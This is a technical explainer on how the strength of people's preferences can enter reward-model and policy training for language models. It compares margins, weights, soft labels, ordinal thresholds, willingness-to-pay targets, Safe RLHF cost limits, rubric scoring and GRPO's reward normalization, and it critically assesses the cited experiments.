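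Developers can tolerate more error in people's ratings when the true values vary widely. Suppose people misjudge values by up to a factor of ten in either direction. They might rate a medical correction worth 100 at 10 and a style improvement worth 0.2 at 2, but the medical correction would still be rated five times as important. Ignoring magnitude would treat the two as equal. But if two improvements are worth 1 and 1.2, errors of that size would often reverse their order, and treating them as equal would be more accurate than using the ratings.

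## Training on strength labels

A developer who has collected grades or amounts of money needs a loss that uses them. Some losses change the reward gap that the model learns for a pair of responses. Others leave the optimal gap unchanged and only give strongly preferred pairs more weight during training.

Suppose an annotator calls the safe answer to the earlier medical prompt "significantly better" than the dangerous one (a true gap of 5), and the smoother answer to the style prompt "slightly better" than the clumsy one (a true gap of 0.2). Let d be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d) for both pairs, so the grades do not affect it.

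### Subtracting a margin

For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons on a scale with four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. It then subtracted a margin m from the gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d - m).$$

Meta tried two sets of margins. In the larger set, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. If the reward model gives both example pairs a gap of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for each. With these margins, the loss is 1.31 for the medical pair and 0.31 for the style pair, so training widens the medical gap faster.

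The margins made the helpfulness reward model slightly more accurate. It ranked 62.5% of held-out pairs correctly without margins, 63.0% with small ones and 62.9% with large ones. The gain was greatest on pairs graded "significantly better", where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% with large margins. But margins also pushed the scores toward extremes, splitting them into two groups, and this effect was stronger with larger margins. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. Accuracy measures only whether the model scores the preferred response higher, so these figures don't show whether the new gaps were closer to people's real strengths of preference.

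According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) adds that Meta still collected four grades for Llama 3, but merged the top two and discarded pairs with the lower two.

### Weighting the loss

For NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by the grade instead:

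$$L = -m \log \sigma(d),$$

where m is 3 for the top grade, which NVIDIA calls "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". At a gap of 2, the medical pair now adds 0.38 to the total loss and the style pair 0.13. They describe this as equivalent to showing the model strongly preferred pairs more often.

A weight and a margin have different effects on the gap that fits best. Suppose many annotators compare each example pair, 90% of them favour the better response in both, and every label on a pair has the same weight or margin. Suppose also that the reward model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. A weight multiplies the pair's whole loss by a constant, so it multiplies the slope by the same constant, and the slope is still zero at the same gap. With a margin, the slope is zero where

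$$0.9\,\sigma(m-d) = 0.1\,\sigma(m+d),$$

and the solution depends on m.

| Loss | Best gap, medical pair | Best gap, style pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

The margin makes the medical gap 1.6 times as large as the style gap, but the true ratio is 25. The developer chose the margins, so the difference between the gaps mostly reflects her choice.

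Real datasets usually have one label per pair. With one label, none of these three losses has a finite best gap, so the gap depends on when training stops, and a weight does affect it. If training adjusts each gap in tiny steps starting from zero, the medical gap is 2.07 when the style gap is 1.07, and 4.46 when the style gap is 3.32. The ratio of the medical gap to the style gap falls from 1.9 to 1.3 and keeps falling toward 1. Because the ratio depends on how long training runs, a developer can't treat it as a measurement of strength.

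Weights are more useful when the model cannot fit every pair. For example, suppose a reward model can only score length. On a medical prompt, the longer answer is significantly better because it contains a warning. On two style prompts, the shorter answer is slightly better. Under the ordinary loss, all three pairs count equally, so the model learns to reward short answers. If the significantly better pair has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, long answers win by 3 to 2. This is the right choice if the warning is worth 5 and each style improvement is worth 0.2. However, with four style prompts, short answers would win again, because a pair with the top grade can never outweigh more than three with the lowest.

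Wang and colleagues compared the losses by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs and testing it on RewardBench, 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two responses. The model scored 92.7 with the weighted loss and 91.5 with either the ordinary or the margin loss. A model trained instead to predict helpfulness ratings by squared error scored 93.0. They conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in them.

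However, a model can rank responses more accurately without better estimates of the gaps between them. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agree more often when one response is clearly better, so giving these pairs more weight may help simply by favouring the most reliable labels.

The advantage nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult prompts, the weighted version scored 52.9, the ordinary one 52.8 and the margin one 52.6, each with a margin of error of about 3 points. All three scored below the starting model's 55.7. The differences among the three are too small to support the paper's claim that the weighted version performed best and that this shows the value of modelling strength.

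### Turning grades into probabilities

A developer can also replace each grade with a probability p that the preferred response really is better:

$$L = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d).$$

The loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, so the best gap d is finite even for a single label. Afsharrad and colleagues, who attribute these soft labels to Apple's work on its own language models, give 95% as a possible value of p for the top grade and 75% for "slightly better". The best gaps are then 2.9 for the medical pair and 1.1 for the style pair. If the style gap rises above 1.1, training brings it back down, whereas neither a weight nor a margin would do this with a single label.

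Liu and colleagues propose defining the probabilities for annotators, telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The right number is far from obvious. A plain-language summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% for the same grade, and the paper's experiments use 80% for the intermediate grade of a five-level scale. The reward gaps corresponding to 75%, 60% and 80% are 1.1, 0.4 and 1.4.

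If annotators follow this instruction and are right on average, soft labels contain the same kind of information as binary labels. Suppose 75% of people prefer a response. Three in four binary labels then add −log σ(d) to the loss and the fourth adds −log σ(−d), so the average equals the soft-label loss with p at 75%. Liu and colleagues prove this in general, so soft and binary labels lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. Soft labels help by reducing noise in a limited dataset. They can't show that a dangerous medical error is worse than an obvious typo if nearly everyone would reject a response for either one.

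The noise reduction can still be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to generate coarser and finer labels for the same pairs, then trained smaller reward models on them, with five runs for each kind of label. For a model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% with binary labels, 81.0% with five levels and 81.9% with exact probabilities. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset barely changed, from 93.3% with binary labels to 93.7% with five levels. The grades were simulated and right on average by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would follow the instruction.

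### Learning where each grade begins

Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and probabilities are all numbers that someone has to choose. Their ordinal regression, outlined earlier, instead learns the thresholds between grades along with the rewards. Suppose "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0.2 to 1, "better" from 1 to 3, and "significantly better" everything above 3. With logistic noise, the probabilities of the two example labels are

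$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(1-d) - \sigma(0.2-d), \qquad P(\text{significantly better}) = \sigma(d-3).$$

The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's grade. For the medical pair, this is Meta's margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the 3 comes from the data. For the style pair, the probability is highest at a gap of 0.6, halfway between the thresholds. A gap of 5 would give "slightly better" a probability of only 1%, so training would reduce the gap. Ordinal regression therefore sets an upper limit on the gap for small preferences, but not for the top grade.

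The overall scale of the rewards and thresholds also has to be limited. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every pair's reward gap between the correct thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds. Without it, the rewards and thresholds grew throughout training. They also tried a loss that has no probability model and penalizes a reward gap for being on the wrong side of any threshold.

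The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained separately on two NVIDIA datasets and tested on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, which treats "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" as equally strong, had the highest average of the six methods in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The results vary a lot between models. After training on HelpSteer2, this method scored 84.3% on RewardBench with one base model, compared with 72.2% for soft labels, but with another it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for soft labels. Each figure comes from one random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is chance.

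In a separate test, Afsharrad and colleagues compared ordinal regression with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With ordinal regression, errors on RewardBench fell from 433 to 282, and when the model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in favour of the worse response fell from 3.83 to 0.50. They argue that this makes the rewards safer for reinforcement learning. The drop in errors is meaningful, but the smaller gaps may partly reflect a smaller scale, since the penalty on thresholds also holds down the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the average gap by 90% without improving the model.

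A more direct test is whether a model's gaps predict the grades people gave. The ordinal model predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of held-out pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues also froze reward models trained with the three other losses and fitted thresholds to their gaps. These predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time with margins, 12.9% with soft labels and 10.9% with weights. Guessing at random among the seven levels would be right 14% of the time. This fits the argument that a weight doesn't teach the model the size of a gap. But the weighted model got 27.2% right on its training pairs, so overfitting may explain much of its poor result on new ones.

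A model can do well on a ranking benchmark such as RewardBench even after learning from the wrong strengths. When Afsharrad and colleagues altered every training grade by one level, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. They also propose a version of ordinal regression for DPO but leave testing it to future work.

### Fitting amounts of money

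Stated willingness to pay gives a target for the gap itself. If w is the amount a labeler would pay for the better response, after scaling, Whitfill and Slocum fit the reward model by squared error:

$$L = (d - w)^2.$$

After fitting the reward model, cardinal RLHF (CRLHF) trains the policy to maximize average reward. Suppose the labeler's amounts are 5 for the medical pair and 0.2 for the style pair, and the reward model gives both a gap of 2. The squared-error losses are 9 and 3.24, and training raises the medical gap to 5 and lowers the style gap to 0.2.

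When the model can't match every amount, squared error favors matching the large ones. Getting the medical gap wrong by 10% adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the loss, while ignoring the style preference completely adds only 0.2² = 0.04. This is the right priority if the amounts are accurate, but one absurdly large label can have more influence than hundreds of careful small ones.

Cardinal DPO, or CDPO, applies the same idea without a separate reward model. As in ordinary DPO, λ times the logarithm of a probability ratio takes the place of each reward:

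$$L = \left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)} - w\right)^2.$$

If λ is 1 and both responses to each prompt start at 50%, the loss is zero when the policy gives the safe medical answer 99.3% of the time and the smoother style answer 55.0% of the time. The earlier table shows the same probabilities for training on the true gaps.

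### When willingness to pay is enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that CRLHF avoids the impossibility result for comparison labels. Their Theorem 4.2 states that, with enough data, it always returns the model that the person most prefers, whatever her preferences and whichever models are available. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Her preferences over models meet the four conditions given earlier, so a sum of rewards r(x, y) represents them.
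- An extra dollar is worth the same to her however much she spends and whichever response she gets. Economists call such utility quasi-linear in money.
- The data include an amount for every pair of responses to every prompt.
- The set of available models is compact, a mathematical condition which ensures that one of them is best.

The proof also requires exact amounts and a reward model flexible enough to match them. By the second assumption, the amount she would pay to replace y with y′ equals r(x, y′) − r(x, y). A reward model with zero squared error therefore gives the correct reward difference for every pair, so it can differ from r only by a constant on each prompt. By the earlier theorem on rescaling, these constants don't affect which model is best, so maximizing the fitted reward gives the same model as maximizing the true reward.

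In practice, developers cannot collect a strength label for every possible pair of responses. They have to rely on the reward model to generalize from a small sample, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will do so.

The true r also includes how often users send each prompt, which a labeler leaves out when stating how much one better response is worth. A developer can account for this frequency by sampling training prompts in proportion to it.

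### Borrowing strength from a binary reward model

Some methods use preference strength in the loss without asking people for it. DPO with an offset (ODPO) applies the margin loss to DPO, with a larger offset for pairs that differ more. REBEL, like CDPO, fits the policy to reward differences by squared error. Whitfill and Slocum point out that ODPO and REBEL both take these differences from a reward model trained on comparison labels.

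Such a method can pass on what that reward model has learned about strength but can't correct it. If the reward model gives the medical and style pairs a gap of 2 each, REBEL trains the policy toward the same gap on both. Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility result therefore still applies. A developer who sees a term for preference strength in a published loss should check whether people supplied the strength values.

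### Testing amounts on pairs of models

Whitfill and Slocum's first experiment, described earlier, used pairs of models that differ on three prompts. CDPO is the algorithm that used the stated amounts. Each algorithm can return either model or any mixture of the two.

In this set-up, if each model always gives the same response to a prompt, training can change only the mixture. DPO then favours the model that wins more prompts, and CDPO favours the model whose wins have the larger total stated amount. In the opening medical example, DPO would choose the model with better style on two prompts, and CDPO would choose the model that corrects the dangerous error. The experiment therefore tests whether adding up three stated amounts predicts a labeler's overall choice better than counting wins does.

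CDPO chose correctly in 90.27% of the 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%, a difference of 6.98 percentage points with a standard error of 1.44. In the 36 cases where the algorithms disagreed and the labeler had a preference, she agreed with CDPO 32 times. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 96%, still well above half.

In the 353 cases where the algorithms agreed, the labeler preferred the other model about 10% of the time, so neither counting wins nor adding amounts can predict every choice. Either some of her answers were inconsistent, or the value of one improvement depended on the others.

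### Training language models on simulated and real amounts

In their second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a real language model on simulated preferences. They treated a reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. CDPO received the exact difference in reward for each pair, while DPO received only a label showing which response was better. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each algorithm for one pass through the data, then used the same reward model to score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

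CDPO raised the average reward over the starting model by about 50% more than DPO did. After 2,000 training steps, its average reward was higher than DPO's after more than 14,000. On validation pairs, the two algorithms did about equally well when the difference in reward was small, and CDPO did better when it was medium or large. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strength labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could get only a tenth as many of them as plain comparisons. The step counts support a figure closer to a seventh, and only if the labels are as accurate as those in this experiment.

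Several features of the experiment favour CDPO. The strength labels had no errors, and the function that supplied them also judged the results. The experiment compares methods by training step rather than by KL divergence from the starting policy, so part of CDPO's gain may come from moving further from that policy.

Much of the simulated truth's scale may also come from comparison labels. Whitfill and Slocum built it by fine-tuning a public reward model from the Skywork family on their own willingness-to-pay data. Liu and colleagues note that the Skywork preference dataset has only binary labels, so the Bradley–Terry assumption may have supplied many of the gaps between the original model's scores. Any set of magnitudes would do for testing whether CDPO can learn from them, but a developer's gain in practice could differ from the simulated gain because real strengths of preference may vary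 more or less than the simulated ones.

The third experiment repeats the training on the amounts people stated. Whitfill and Slocum measured how often each trained model favoured the labeler's preferred response in held-out pairs. They also weighted the pairs by the stated amounts, and by a language model's (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's) rating of how important the improvement was.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
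|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by Claude's rating of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did no better on the average pair, but it did better on pairs that mattered more and lost some accuracy on style. Strength labels should produce this trade-off. But the style percentages would fit 6 and 5 correct answers out of 9, so the loss on style may rest on very few pairs.

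The table is weak evidence that the gain is large. Choosing at random would pick the preferred response half the time, so neither model learned much about the average held-out pair. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, which is about two more wins per hundred comparisons, and they give no margin of error. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the algorithms' scores differed by less than half a percentage point, so CDPO didn't make the model noticeably more truthful or better informed.

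The size of the advantage also depends heavily on λ. On pairs weighted by amount, CDPO leads by 3.9 percentage points at a λ of 0.1, the setting used for the figures above, and by 28.4 points at 0.01. At 0.25 it leads by 5.4 points, but both models favour the preferred response on only 34% of unweighted pairs, well below chance. CDPO is ahead on the weighted measures at every setting, which supports the direction of the effect, but its lead varies too much to predict how much another developer would gain.

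In the training runs, CDPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as its labels. It fits a finite target by squared error, while DPO keeps widening the gap on a pair that has a single label. Either difference could have produced the gain. A developer could separate them by training a third model with CDPO's loss but the same target for every pair, so that training uses only the order of the responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' method, described earlier, has a loss of this form. If the third model did as well as CDPO, the gain would come from the loss, and the developer could get it without collecting strength labels.

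## Setting the importance of cases by rule

Strength labels are expensive to collect, and a developer often knows beforehand that a dangerous medical answer matters more than a clumsy sentence. She can build that judgement into training by changing how often a kind of prompt appears, scaling its rewards, limiting the harm she will accept, or assigning points to each mistake. Some of these choices have much less effect than they seem to, and a common training method can cancel them.

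### Sampling a prompt more often or multiplying its reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the standard training objective as an average over prompts, with the KL penalty inside the average. A prompt that makes up a share q(x) of the training data therefore contributes its average reward minus its own penalty, both multiplied by q(x). Sampling the prompt k times as often multiplies both terms by k. Multiplying its reward by c changes only the reward term. The best policies for that prompt are

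$$k\,q(x)\big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

$$q(x)\big(\mathbb{E}[c\,r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{c\,r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The factor k drops out because the policy that maximizes a quantity also maximizes k times that quantity. The factor c stays in the exponent and multiplies every reward gap on the prompt. In the earlier example, a reward model learned a gap of 2 on both a medical prompt and a style prompt, but the true gap was 5 on the medical prompt and 0.2 on the style prompt.

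| Adjustment (λ = 1) | Safe medical answer | Smoother style answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Medical prompt sampled ten times as often | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Medical reward × 2.5, style reward ÷ 10 | 99.3% | 55.0% |

This assumes that the policy can vary freely from prompt to prompt and that training continues until it reaches the optimum. In practice, training stops earlier, so the policy gets closer to the optimum on prompts that appear more often. A real policy also shares parameters across prompts, so how often each prompt is sampled affects the optimum itself.

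Suppose the policy can learn only how often to give the longer of two answers, and this rate must be the same on both prompts. The longer answer is the safe one on the medical prompt and the clumsy one on the style prompt, and the reward model again gives both prompts a gap of 2. With equal sampling, the two prompts cancel out and the rate stays at 50%. Sampling the medical prompt three times as often as the style prompt raises the rate to 73%, and sampling it nine times as often raises it to 83%. Changing the sampling cannot raise it above 88.1%, the rate the policy would learn from the medical prompt alone. With equal sampling, multiplying the medical reward by 3 raises the rate to 88.1%, and multiplying it by 5 raises it to 98.2%.

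Without a KL penalty, the difference between the two methods disappears, because sampling a prompt k times as often and multiplying its reward by k push the policy equally hard on average. Liu and colleagues say that developers can drop the penalty when training reasoning models, which they usually reward with rule-based checks instead of a reward model.

Multiplying the rewards on a prompt by some factor is equivalent to dividing λ by that factor on the same prompt. A developer who multiplies medical rewards by ten therefore also cuts the protection against reward model errors to a tenth, on the prompts where those errors could do the most damage.

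The factor also multiplies every reward gap on the prompt. If the reward model gives a gap of 2 for correcting a dangerous dose and 1 for a smoother sentence in the same answer, a factor of 2.5 turns these into 5 and 2.5. The developer has set the importance of the prompt, but the correction still counts twice as much as the smoother sentence, as the reward model learned. To make harm count more on medical prompts without also giving style more weight, she has to score harm separately.

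### Putting a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) modeled harm separately from helpfulness. Crowdworkers first labeled each response safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared the two responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model r on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model c on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.

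The safety marks matter because you can add any constant to the costs for a prompt without contradicting the comparison labels, and a limit on cost means nothing until these constants are fixed. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, so zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt. The marks don't fix the scale, so how much worse one unsafe response is than another still comes from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

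They originally wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. That would suit the developer described earlier who accepts no risk of a dangerous answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead. With a limit d, the problem is to maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d, and the usual way to solve it is to look for a balance point of

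$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\mu\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d\big)=\mathbb{E}[r-\mu c]+\mu d,\qquad \mu\ge 0.$$

Training alternates between two steps. One updates the policy to increase this quantity, and the other raises the multiplier μ if the average cost is above the limit or lowers it if the average cost is below. The term μd doesn't depend on the policy, so for a given μ the policy trains on the single reward r − μc. One unit of cost cancels μ units of reward, which makes μ an exchange rate between harm and helpfulness.

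The following example uses invented numbers to show where the rate comes from. Four kinds of request are equally common, and the policy can give each either a full answer or a cautious one without penalty.

| Request | Helpfulness gained by a full answer | Added cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two common drugs interact | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| How to treat a burn at home | 4 | 2 | 2 |
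| How to stop taking an antidepressant | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| How to set a broken bone | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Each limit on average cost implies an exchange rate, μ, even though the developer never stated one. If the limit is 1, the best policy always answers the first two kinds and answers the third kind one time in three, and μ is 1. If the limit is 0.5, the policy always answers the first kind and answers the second kind half the time, and μ is 2. If the limit is 0.2, it answers only the first kind, four times in five, and μ is 6.

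The rate also depends on the mix of prompts. If she adds harmless requests until they are half of the data, the same limit of 0.5 allows twice as much cost on the original four kinds, and μ falls from 2 to 1. Sampling therefore affects even a fully flexible policy here, because a single limit applies to all the prompts together. Dai and colleagues changed their mix at the start of each of three rounds of training, and from the second round they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Such changes can alter what a fixed limit implies. Because the limit applies to the average cost, many clearly safe responses, which have negative costs, can also offset a dangerous one.

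The three rounds started from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and produced a model that human evaluators found both more helpful and less harmful. This shows the method can improve both qualities, but a developer still has to decide whether she likes the rate at which it trades one for the other.

Later work mostly changes what the limit applies to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and offers a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method does not change the model's weights and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe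 RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty in place of a changing multiplier, so the developer again chooses the exchange rate.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, make the limit easier to state by scoring a violation as 1 and anything else as 0. A limit of 0.01 then means that at most 1% of responses may break the rule. Most developers could choose this limit more confidently than they could say how many style improvements would make up for one dangerous answer. But a single rule of this kind treats mild and lethal violations the same, so a developer who cares about the difference needs a separate limit for each.

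### Points within a case

A rubric lets a developer say which parts of an answer matter most. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the criteria for each question and labels them. "Essential" criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, "optional" ones cover style or extra depth, and "pitfall" ones cover common mistakes. Each criterion also gets a weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several language models propose criteria and merges their lists. In both papers, the developer writes the general rule, and language models apply it to each question.

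HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models handle conversations about health, relies on physicians instead. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign each criterion a nonzero number of points from −10 to 10. A GPT-4 model judges whether the response meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. The overall score is the average across conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

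Within a conversation, the points give strength of preference, so advice worth 10 points counts twice as much as advice worth 5. Dividing by the maximum changes how points compare between conversations, as two invented examples show.

| Conversation | Most points available | Criterion | Points | Change in the conversation's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden chest pain | 50 | Tells the user to call an ambulance | 10 | 0.2 |
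| Choosing a sunscreen | 5 | Mentions reapplying it | 5 | 1.0 |

Mentioning the sunscreen now counts five times as much as calling the ambulance. Each point in a conversation with a maximum of M is worth 1/M, so points are worth less where physicians wrote longer or more generous rubrics. A perfect answer beats one with no points by 1 in every conversation, so the division has the same effect as the separate 0-to-1 scales in the opening medical example. It also scales penalties. A mistake worth −10 lowers the chest-pain score by 0.2 and would lower the sunscreen score by 2.

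The division serves a reasonable purpose by keeping the longest rubrics from dominating the average. Adding up all the points and dividing once by the total would make the ambulance worth twice as much as the sunscreen, but it would also make a conversation count more just because its rubric has more criteria. Neither rule measures importance, so a developer who has a view about it can keep the division and then multiply each conversation's score by a factor she chooses.

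Rubric rewards used in training have the same property. The reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the absolute weights of the good criteria a response meets and the bad ones it avoids, then divides by the total for all the prompt's criteria, so it always lies between 0 and 1. If a rubric gives 10 for a warning, 2 for a friendly tone and −8 for a wrong dose, an answer that gets everything right except the dose scores (10 + 2)/(10 + 2 + 8) = 0.6.

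*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, has a stricter rule. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for the good criteria, so the wrong dose would reduce the score from 1 to 0, however friendly the response was. But a mistake can still lower the score by at most 1 in every case.

Many developers also train on rubrics and verifiable rewards together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports a study in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better together than either did alone. Developers who combine them also have to choose the relative size of the two rewards, which is another decision about importance.

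### How GRPO cancels a factor

A developer who has multiplied her medical rewards may find that nothing changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. It then turns each reward into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

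$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Multiplying every reward for a prompt by 100 multiplies both the numerator of each advantage and the standard deviation by 100, so the advantages stay the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the advantages either.

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
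|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 0, 100 | −1, 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 1, 100 | −0.72, −0.70, 1.41 |

With two responses, GRPO's advantages keep only the sign of the reward difference. Vojnovic and Yun show that the reward term then matches the one in Nash learning, which needs only comparisons. A developer could pay for strength labels and fit a reward model to them, only for GRPO to turn the model's scores back into comparison labels. With three or more responses, the advantages keep the relative spacing between responses but still don't reflect how important the prompt is.

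The division also introduces weights that nobody chose. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the policy is right with probability p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it weights the prompt by 2 when p is 50%, by 4.6 when p is 5% or 95%, and by 10 when p is 1% or 99%. Liu and colleagues call this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "question-level difficulty bias". In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated from the success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that the division raised the share of the training signal that goes to extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

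A prompt that goes wrong 1% of the time gets the same large weight whether the error is dangerous or stylistic. With eight responses per prompt, 92% of groups for such a prompt would contain no error, so every advantage in them would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them. A variant called DAPO discards these groups but keeps the division for the rest, so it doesn't bring back the developer's factor.

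### Whether to drop the division

Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation in a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean, so multiplying a prompt's rewards by 100 also multiplies its advantages by 100. Vojnovic and Yun find that this change makes the reward term the same as in standard RLHF. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Dr. GRPO's incorrect answers were much shorter than GRPO's, while its reward followed a similar course. But Dr. GRPO also removes a division by response length, which more likely caused the shorter answers, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

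Other researchers have tested or analysed the division separately. *Part I* (2025) finds that dropping it makes training more stable when nearly all the rewards are the same, and makes little difference otherwise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division amplifies random error on prompts where rewards vary little. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), it also biases the advantages when outcomes are partly random, which makes models overconfident. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) omits the division from all its methods, partly because dividing keeps only the sign of the reward difference when a group has two responses.

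The best argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation is that it can speed up learning. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, show that in a simplified model, the objective for a prompt curves less when its rewards vary less. Training can safely take larger steps where the objective curves less, and the division produces larger steps there. They prove that this speeds up learning if each question has one correct answer and updates for different questions don't interfere. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the division put it about 3 percentage points ahead on easy questions and 7 on hard ones after 300 steps, though the lead then narrowed. The division made no clear difference with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO kept improving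 on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled.

These results measure success on questions that all count equally. They are a reason to keep the division when a developer has no view about which questions matter more, but they don't show that it is harmless when she has deliberately made some rewards larger. Dropping the division also requires retuning. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when only one response in the group is correct, dropping it shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 with groups of 8 and up to 10 with groups of 64 to 128.

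A developer can also keep her factor and still benefit from the division. The simplest way is to multiply the advantages by the factor after dividing. She can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the relative sizes of rewards on different prompts. However, Ge and colleagues found that this worked less well in the 1.5-billion-parameter model than dividing prompt by prompt.

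Their own variant, IS-GRPO, keeps the division but samples each prompt in proportion to the standard deviation of its rewards, which cancels the division on average. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 100 would also multiply their standard deviation by 100, so training would sample that prompt 100 times as often relative to the others. Without a KL penalty, as in their training, this would restore the factor of 100 that the division removes. With a penalty, the factor would only increase how often the prompt is sampled, which doesn't change the optimum of a fully flexible policy.

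Ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better of two responses earned 2 points or 1. When the points come from two different checks, *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each check's rewards separately and adds the results, so a response that wins on both checks gets a larger advantage than one that wins on only one. This does not restore a prompt's importance, because multiplying all the rewards on a prompt by 100 still leaves the advantages unchanged.

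Separate normalization can also change an exchange rate that a developer has set. Girgis and colleagues normalize reward and cost separately in their constrained method because changing one multiplier after the two are combined would also change the standard deviation that divides everything else. In a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their version stayed within its limits better without losing performance. They acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

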